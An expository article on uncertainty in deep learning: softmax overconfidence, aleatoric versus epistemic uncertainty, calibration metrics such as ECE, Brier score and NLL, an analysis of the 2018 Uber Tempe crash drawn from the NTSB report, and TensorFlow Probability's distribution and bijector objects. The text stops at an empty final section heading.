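# Uncertainty in deep learning: probability distributions in the main software frameworks, and calibrated confidence for safe use

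## What it means for a neural network to report its uncertainty

A neural network computes its output by passing an input through layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Deep learning is the use of networks with many such layers. These networks normally return only an answer, such as that the object ahead is a pedestrian or that the wall is 23 metres away. Work on uncertainty in deep learning tries to add a usable measure of how likely each answer is to be wrong.

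In January 2018, Will Knight reported in MIT Technology Review (*Google and others are building AI systems that doubt themselves*) that researchers at Google and Uber were modifying the two most popular deep-learning frameworks to handle probability, so that programs would "know when they should doubt themselves". Much of the case for this was about safety. Dustin Tran, who worked on the problem at Google, told Knight that a self-driving car that doesn't measure its own uncertainty can make a fatal error. Tran's adviser David Blei, a professor of statistics and computer science at Columbia University, thought that combining deep learning with probabilistic programming (writing a model as a program whose variables are random) was powerful in principle, but he saw "many, many technical challenges".

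*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) discusses a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Kendall and Gal argue that if the system had assigned high uncertainty to that interpretation, it might have made a better decision and likely avoided the disaster. This is plausible, but their experiments involved labelling pixels and estimating depth in images, and did not test whether uncertainty estimates improve driving decisions.

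### What a network returns

A framework is the software library in which people build and train networks. The two main ones in 2018 were TensorFlow, from Google, and PyTorch, from Facebook. A framework supplies ready-made layers, runs the arithmetic on graphics processors, and automatically calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. Training uses this information to adjust the weights. Normally, layers pass each other arrays of plain numbers. Adding distributions to a framework lets a program also handle an object such as "a normal distribution with mean 23 and standard deviation 2", draw samples from it, and compute how probable it makes an observed value.

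An ordinary regressor, a network that predicts a quantity, returns one number and no measure of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal give the example of estimating depth from a picture. The estimate should be confident for an image with rich texture and strong vanishing lines and very uncertain for a featureless wall, but an ordinary regressor's output doesn't show this difference.

A classifier, which picks one of $K$ classes, looks better off. Its last layer produces one real number per class, the logit $z_k$, which can be negative or very large and has no natural unit. The softmax function then turns the logits into the values that users see:

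$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. For example, a network with the classes pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle might output logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the softmax values are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These values form a predictive distribution, the probabilities a model assigns to every possible answer for one input. The largest, 0.84, is the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted answer.

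The formula guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to 1, whatever the three logits are. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 0.98, although the image and the answer, "pedestrian", stay the same. A picture of a fallen tree would also get three values that sum to 1, because the network has no fourth class for it.

Training pushes a network's probabilities towards real frequencies, up to a point. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to what happened. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the true probabilities minimise this loss in expectation. But a network trains on a finite set of examples, and a big enough network ends up classifying nearly all of them correctly. It can then lower the loss further just by raising its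 confidence. This higher confidence carries over to new inputs, on which the network still makes mistakes.

Guo and colleagues observed roughly this when they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. During part of one such ResNet's training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its negative log-likelihood on the same images got worse, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities became poorer. Confidence also matched accuracy less well in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causation. These were image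 classifiers of the mid-2010s, and the pattern may not hold for every later design, but the results show that a softmax value can greatly overstate the probability that a prediction is correct, even when the classifier is good.

### Noise and ignorance

A confidence of one half can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin and a word. Before a coin toss, the best possible forecast gives one half to heads and one half to tails, and watching the coin for longer will not improve it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and which more data of the same kind would not remove. Someone who speaks no Swahili, asked whether *kichwa* means head or tail, would also give one half to each, but a dictionary would show that it means head. This is epistemic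 uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. The distinction should matter a good deal to anyone who can refuse to answer, wait or collect more data, though it may not matter to someone who must answer at once.

A single softmax output cannot separate the two. The usual method needs several models, for instance a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks trained from different random starts whose predicted probabilities one averages. Suppose two networks both give heads 0.5. Their average is 0.5, and they agree. Suppose instead that one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is still 0.5, but now each network is nearly certain and they contradict each other. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, puts numbers on the difference:

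$$\underbrace{H(\text{average prediction})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Both pairs have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the pair that agrees, all of it is aleatoric. For the pair that disagrees, 0.08 bits are aleatoric and 0.92 are epistemic.

Recent research has found that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, count seven schools of thought on what the two terms mean. In one of their examples, a learner has narrowed a coin's chance of heads down to exactly 0 or exactly 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible, since only two are left. Aleatoric uncertainty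 also depends on the model, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. In practice the two estimates may barely differ. Mucsányi and colleagues, whose results Kirchhof and colleagues report, found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between them across a wide range of methods.

Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the split's popularity in machine learning to work that Yarin Gal and his co-authors published in 2016 and 2017. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), they object that the disagreement term only estimates how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and that the estimate may be very inaccurate.

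Whether more data could reduce uncertainty also depends on which data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two regions and one hidden bit. All the training data come from the first region, where every label is a coin flip unrelated to the hidden bit. In the second region, the label equals the bit. A million more examples from the first region leave the uncertainty about the second at exactly one bit, while a single example from the second region removes it. Real data rarely split so cleanly, and Young shows that even a small share of examples from the second region will eventually remove the uncertainty if the dataset is large enough. For a car, more miles of the usual kind may therefore do very little to reduce uncertainty about a rare situation. "Aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful as rough labels for noise and ignorance, as long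 as nobody treats a number labelled "epistemic" as a measure of everything missing from the model's training.

### Calibration, with a worked example

Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test photographs that a network called EfficientNet got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%. Two examples picked out because they were wrong are weak evidence of a fault, since a model whose 83% answers are right exactly 83% of the time still gets about one in six of them wrong. Testing whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy requires many predictions, including the correct ones.

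Calibration is the property to test: agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Of answers given at 80%, 80% should be correct. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Nobody can check this directly, because a confidence of exactly 0.8134 may occur only once. The standard workaround is to sort predictions into $M$ groups (bins) of similar confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

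$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions and $|B_m|$ the number in group $m$. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, at only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
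| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065, an average gap of six and a half percentage points. The top row is more worrying than that average. At a true accuracy of 95%, one would expect two or three errors in 50 predictions, but there are eight, and these are the predictions a system would act on without asking anyone. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap, here 0.11. The gap in the bottom row means very little, because with 20 predictions and a true accuracy of 0.60, chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy by about 0.11 in either direction. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so this noise never cancels out, and even a perfectly calibrated model will almost always score above zero on a small sample.

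A worse problem with ECE is that a model can get a perfect score and still be useless. Suppose 10% of the people who come to a clinic have some disease, and a model returns "10%" for every one of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of them are ill, but its predictions don't help a doctor decide which patient to examine. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that always returning the base rate is calibrated but uninformative.

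### Scores that reward true probabilities

What one wants is a score that penalises miscalibration and uninformative forecasts alike. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does so. Averaged over $n$ predictions, it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome $y_i$ that occurred for input $x_i$. With natural logarithms, giving 0.95 to what happens costs 0.05 and giving it 0.05 costs 3.0. Giving it zero costs infinity. The same score works for a regressor that outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where the cost of an observation $y$ is, up to a constant,

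$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2.$$

A large variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term of the loss, so, as Kendall and Gal explain, the network cannot minimize the loss by predicting high uncertainty for every input. The network learns the variance from its prediction errors, so it doesn't need uncertainty labels.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for the US Weather Bureau, at a time when meteorologists had disagreed for over half a century about how to grade forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. In the form that Ovadia and colleagues use, for one prediction over $K$ classes,

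$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - o_k)^2,$$

with $o_k = 1$ for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower is better. For a yes-or-no event this reduces to $(p - o)^2$, so even the worst possible forecast costs only 1. (Some researchers leave out the division by $K$, so one should check before comparing published figures.)

NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected cost is

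$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

whose derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$. The minimum is therefore at $p = q$. It is easy to write down a sensible-looking score that fails this test. Take the absolute difference $|p - o|$, with $q = 0.7$. Reporting the true 0.7 costs 0.42 on average, while reporting a flat 1 costs 0.30. Anyone who trained or selected models on that score would be paying for overconfidence.

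The 100 predictions show what the scores measure. Each confidence serves as a forecast of the probability that the answer is right, so the model can be compared with two alternatives. The first is the same model with its confidences corrected to the observed accuracies (0.84, 0.80 and 0.55). The second always gives the overall accuracy, 0.77, as its confidence.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
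|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.550 |
| Corrected confidences | 0 | 0.165 | 0.508 |
| Always 0.77 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.539 |

ECE cannot distinguish the corrected model from the constant. Brier and NLL both correctly rank the corrected model first, but they order the other two differently. The original model scores better than the constant on Brier but worse on NLL because its eight errors at 95% confidence account for over 40% of its NLL. Ovadia and colleagues list this sensitivity to extreme probabilities as a drawback of NLL, but whether it is one depends on the use. A heavy penalty for a confident mistake seems about right when that mistake means a collision.

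The Brier score also separates calibration from usefulness, because it equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is how unpredictable the outcomes are overall, here 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, here 0.0066, and despite the name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each group departs from the overall accuracy, here 0.0124. The constant forecast has zero reliability and zero resolution, so it gives no basis for choosing which cases to hand to a person. With this model, if the 20 predictions at 0.60 are handed over, accuracy on the remaining 80 is 82.5%, compared with 77% on all 100.

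### From a distribution to a decision

Guo and colleagues outlined how a system might use confidence estimates. If a car's detection network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstruction, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. If a diagnostic network has low confidence, control should go to a doctor. This improves safety only if four conditions hold in sequence. First, the network has to output a distribution, which is the part that changes to a framework can supply. Second, the distribution has to be calibrated, which only test data with known answers can establish. Third, it has to stay calibrated on new data. Ovadia and colleagues warn that calibration that looks good on data like the training set can fail under even a mild shift in the inputs. Fourth, someone or some other part of the software has to act on the number, which requires a confidence threshold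 set in advance and a fallback that works in the time available.

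## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's automated-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and did not predict that she would enter the car's path until it was too late. Researchers had been arguing for about two years that cars need to measure their own uncertainty to avoid this kind of failure. Investigators published the software's output almost moment by moment, so we can roughly estimate how much a better measure of uncertainty would have helped.

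### The argument before the crash

The Tesla crash of May 2016, which Kendall and Gal used as their example, supports the argument less than it seems to. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when a truck crossed the highway in front of him near Williston, Florida. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, reported that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver took no action either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention and over-reliance on the automation. According to CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation,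 lack of safeguards’*, the NTSB also concluded that Autopilot had functioned as programmed, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise a truck crossing from a side road. If so, more uncertainty about the white shape ahead would have made no difference unless Tesla had also written software to act on that uncertainty.

Before the crash, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had included robustness to distributional shift among five research problems. A system should detect when its inputs are unlike its training data and behave cautiously, but systems usually make confident mistakes instead.

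Kendall and Gal had some evidence that a network can detect unfamiliar images. They ran the same network 50 times on each image, switching off a different random part of it each time, and used the variation between the outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A depth-estimating network trained on outdoor scenes had an average epistemic variance of 2.78 on new outdoor scenes and 4.87 on indoor ones, while its aleatoric variance barely changed (0.485 and 0.461). In a network that labelled the pixels of road scenes, the epistemic measure rose nearly ninefold on indoor scenes. But the aleatoric measure also more than doubled, which doesn't fit their claim that only epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data.

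Their numbers also show that an alarm threshold set for one network would not work for another. A depth network trained on a quarter of the outdoor data had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on familiar kinds of scenes, above the 4.87 that the network trained on all of it had on unfamiliar rooms.

The method was also far too slow for a car. One pass through the network took 150 milliseconds on a fast graphics card of the time, and taking 50 samples often made processing 50 times slower. A single image would then take 7.5 seconds, longer than the whole encounter in Tempe. Kendall and Gal left a real-time method for epistemic uncertainty to future research.

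In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues worked out how the rest of the car should use such estimates. A self-driving car's software typically works in stages. Perception finds and labels objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and a decision stage chooses how to steer and brake. In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path, and perception misses both the oncoming car's flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane.

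Suppose perception gives a 40% probability that the indicator is on. If it passes on only the likelier answer, "off", the prediction stage and every later stage treat that 40% chance as zero. Passing on the probability instead lets the prediction stage calculate a substantial chance of a turn, so the car can slow down. McAllister and colleagues therefore wanted every stage, including perception, to pass a distribution to the next rather than a hard decision.

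The junction was hypothetical, and they did not build or test such a car. As far as they knew, nobody had studied how a prediction stage should use uncertain inputs about its surroundings, and they expected doing so in real time could be extremely difficult. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* only for the point that metrics are hard to specify without unintended consequences. Their own example of a bad metric was collision safety alone, because a car optimised only for that would never move.

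### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the Tempe crash. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which included a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber had also released Pyro, a probabilistic programming library, but the NTSB's description of the car's software does not mention it, and there is no evidence that the car used it.

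The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. Objects labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded that object's previous positions.

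The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
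| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the delay before braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the delay ends and an alarm sounds |
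| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The woman was walking from left to right across the car's path the whole time. Her past positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined it with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane like traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward.

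By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian, and avoiding her required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), the most that Uber let the software use. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking above that limit or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it had adopted it because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when this delay began.

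When that second ended, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had designed it to sound an alarm and start slowing gradually in this case, rather than brake hard just to soften the impact. The car had earlier slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph for a planned right turn at the next junction, not because of the pedestrian.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. This left the operator to intervene if Uber's system failed. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show. She looked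 down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

### What a distribution could have changed

The NTSB published the label at each moment but no probabilities, so the software's confidence in each label is unknown. The repeated switching suggests that several labels had similar scores, though changing sensor data could also explain it. A predictive distribution over object types would at least have let the next stage take such a near-tie into account.

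What McAllister and colleagues propose would then amount to adding up the danger over all the types $k$ that the object might be:

$$P(\text{enters the lane}) = \sum_k P(k)\; P(\text{enters the lane} \mid k, \text{past positions})$$

An example with invented probabilities shows how much depends on the second factor. The third column roughly follows the car's actual design, which discarded an object's past positions when it relabelled the object and did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing. The fourth column assumes that the software keeps the past positions and gives weight to the sideways movement.

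| Type | Probability of type | Chance of entering the lane, positions discarded | Chance of entering the lane, positions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bicycle | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 0.012 | 0.61 |

If the system discards the object's earlier positions when the label changes, a distribution over types gives a danger of about 1%, because it averages over predictions that are all wrong in the same direction. If the system keeps the positions, the distribution gives 61%, and even a hard choice of "vehicle" gives 30%, which should be enough to make a car slow down. Most of the improvement therefore comes from keeping the positions, which requires no probabilities. The distribution is still useful because it doubles the estimated danger when the most likely label is wrong.

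The software could increase braking at 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7 m/s². Under these limits, a stop from 44.7 mph (20 metres per second) takes about 42 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. After first detecting the pedestrian, the software therefore had about 3.4 seconds to predict that she would cross if it was to stop the car in time. A stop begun by then would have stayed within the normal limits, so the one-second delay would not have applied.

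Uber's later changes are some evidence that this was feasible. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, and let it assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash whose details its engineers already knew. The new software also recognised her correctly, which the old one never did, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the positions helped. The NTSB does not list a distribution over object types among the changes.

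Other causes would have remained however good the probabilities were. One was that Uber left crossing outside a crosswalk off the software's list of possible goals for pedestrians. Uber knew that people did this. Its test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course included dummies that did so. Lowering a network's confidence in the listed goals would not have added the missing one.

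The braking policy was another factor. Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little, because braking could only build up gradually. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the old limits, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and had the software brake even when that would only reduce the force of a crash.

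The disabled Volvo system might have prevented the crash without Uber's software recognising anything. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, and its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB describes the pedestrian system's capabilities. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course at the correct speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

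The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they detect failures less often when the failures are rare. An uncertainty alarm when the labels began switching, 3.8 seconds before impact, might have made the operator look up in time. This seems to be the best case for a simple use of uncertainty in Tempe, but it depends on whether Uber could have kept such alarms from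 going off all day for harmless objects.

### The cost of braking at every doubt

Suppose a collision costs $C$, an unnecessary emergency stop costs $F$, and the car estimates the probability of a collision as $p$. If braking would prevent the collision, the expected cost of not braking is $pC$ and that of braking needlessly is $(1-p)F$. The car should therefore brake when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + C}.$$

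If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for braking is about 0.001. Even with perfect calibration, 999 of every 1,000 hard stops made at exactly this probability would be needless. The calibration that matters is at probabilities near this threshold, and checking it takes a very large number of test cases. A model whose 80% and 90% predictions are well calibrated could still be wrong by a factor of ten at such low probabilities.

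Needless stops can also hurt people, mainly by causing the car behind to hit the one that stops. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't give the reasons, and ordinary cars are hit from behind too, so these figures don't show that excessive caution was to blame. They do make Uber's concern about false alarms understandable, although a one-second pause with no alert was a bad way to address it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its report is weak evidence about traffic at 45 mph.

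A car can also brake gently, an option between an emergency stop and doing nothing, and here a distribution has an advantage over a label. Mild braking has few drawbacks, so a much lower probability can be enough to trigger it, and it gains time for a better look. Suppose Uber's car had braked at a gentle 2 m/s² from 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away. It would have reached the same spot a second later, at about 23 mph instead of 39, and by then the woman might have walked clear. In most of Volvo's simulations, the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to get past. A 10% or 20% probability that she would cross could have justified gentle braking, even if it could not justify an emergency stop, but the car would have needed a prediction stage that gave such a probability.

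### What regulators and standards ask for

When the NTSB issued its report in November 2019, NHTSA had neither required safety standards nor a test procedure for automated driving systems. It offered guidance on 12 safety elements and invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, which did not need its approval. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator in the car. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators before allowing them to test. None of the NTSB's six recommendations mentioned uncertainty estimates.

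Since the crash, standards bodies have published UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. A developer who relied on low confidence to slow a car down would presumably have to defend that choice in the safety case. The developer would need evidence that confidence falls when the software is likely to be wrong, and that the operator or backup system then has time to act, unlike in Tempe, where the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

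## TensorFlow Probability: networks that output a distribution

Uber's software in Tempe passed a single label from perception to prediction. To pass a distribution, a program needs an object that can hold one and works with the rest of a deep-learning framework. Statisticians had long had collections of distributions, such as those in the R language and in SciPy, a scientific library for Python. Dillon, Langmore and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *TensorFlow Distributions* that existing libraries lacked features deep learning needs, including support for graphics processors and automatic calculation of gradients (how much a small change in each parameter changes the result). Their library, part of TensorFlow 1.4, had 56 distributions, and Google was already using it in production systems. It became the base of TensorFlow Probability, which Google announced in April 2018.

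### A distribution as an object

Each distribution in the library is an object with at least two methods, `sample` and `log_prob`. `sample` draws random outcomes. `log_prob` takes an outcome and returns the natural logarithm of its probability, or of its probability density if the quantity is continuous. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a wall as a normal distribution with a mean of 23 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. `sample` might return 21.4 the first time and 24.9 the next. For a distance of 25 metres, `log_prob` always returns −2.11, which corresponds to a density of 0.12 per metre.

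Logarithms keep long products of probabilities within a computer's range. If each of 1,000 pixels has a probability of 0.1, the whole picture has a probability of $10^{-1000}$, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Its natural logarithm is about −2,303, which a computer stores easily.

Dillon and colleagues set strict conditions for these distribution objects. Every method must run in reasonable (expected polynomial) time, and every method except `sample` must use an exact formula rather than an estimate from random draws. For example, the entropy of a mixture of distributions has no tractable formula, so the library provides a lower bound instead. These conditions rule out some natural operations. A programmer can't add two distributions with a plus sign, because the distribution of a sum usually requires an integral with no closed form. To find how much room a car will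 have left after braking, a programmer would generally have to sample the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance many times and subtract. `log_prob` is also exact only for the distribution the network produced, which may not match the actual distance to the obstacle.

Speed creates another difficulty. Graphics processors are fast when they do the same arithmetic on large arrays, so a program normally handles many examples and many random draws at once, and it is easy to lose track of what each dimension of an array means. The library therefore separates three kinds of dimension:

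- The sample shape counts independent draws from the same distribution.
- The batch shape counts separate distributions of the same family, such as one for each image in a group.
- The event shape describes a single outcome, whose parts may depend on each other.

Dillon and colleagues give the example of three normal distributions in the plane, each with a different mean. Ten draws from each give an array of shape [10, 3, 2], for ten draws, three distributions and two coordinates. The probabilities of those draws have shape [10, 3], because each pair of coordinates has a single probability.

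A mistake about which values form a single event can change the probabilities a model assigns. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels could be treated as 784 separate distributions, each with its own log-probability, or as a single event with one log-probability. The `Independent` wrapper converts the first form into the second by adding up the 784 log-probabilities. This is correct only if the pixels are independent given the network's output, and often they aren't. If a network's distance estimate is wrong for one patch of a wall, it will probably be wrong for the next patch too. When each of two patches has a 10% chance of a serious error, the chance of both is 1% if the errors are independent, but 10% if they always occur together.

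### Bijectors

A normal distribution describes short distances poorly because it allows negative values. With a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 1 metre, it gives negative distances a 16% probability. Taking the exponential of a normally distributed number avoids this, because the result is always positive. The result follows a log-normal distribution, which Dillon, Shwe and Tran build in *Introducing TensorFlow Probability* (2018) by combining a standard normal distribution with an object called `Exp`.

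`Exp` is a bijector, the library's term for an invertible, differentiable function packaged with the calculations that a distribution needs. Sampling from the new distribution is simple: draw $x$ from the old one and compute $y = F(x)$. Computing a density is harder, because $F$ stretches some parts of the number line more than others. If $p_X$ is the old density, the new one is

$$p_Y(y) = p_X\bigl(F^{-1}(y)\bigr)\,\bigl|DF^{-1}(y)\bigr|.$$

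The first factor is the density of the $x$ that produced $y$. The second corrects for the stretching. In one dimension, it is the absolute value of the inverse function's derivative, and in several dimensions, the absolute value of the determinant of its matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian).

For the log-normal, $F^{-1}(y) = \ln y$, whose derivative is $1/y$. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density,

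$$p_Y(y) = \frac{1}{y}\,\varphi(\ln y).$$

At $y = 2$, $\ln 2$ is 0.693 and $\varphi(0.693)$ is 0.314, so the density is $0.314 / 2 = 0.157$. The 2 is there because outcomes between 2 and 2.02 come from an interval half as wide, from 0.693 to 0.703. Without this division, the total probability would be about 1.65 instead of 1.

A bijector thus needs three functions: the transformation, its inverse, and the logarithm of the correction factor. Keeping bijectors separate from distributions saves a great deal of code, since 56 distributions and 22 bijectors make 1,232 possible pairs, though not all make sense. Programmers can also chain bijectors or run them backwards. The library builds normal distributions in several dimensions by shifting and scaling one-dimensional ones.

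The function inside a bijector can contain a neural network. Chains of such functions, called flows, turn a simple distribution into a much richer one, such as one over images. Inverting them can be slow, so the library stores the input and output of each transformation. When a program computes the log-probability of a sample it has just drawn, the library can look up the original $x$ rather than recompute it. For one type of flow, the computation then grows linearly with the number of dimensions rather than quadratically.

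### Gradients through random samples

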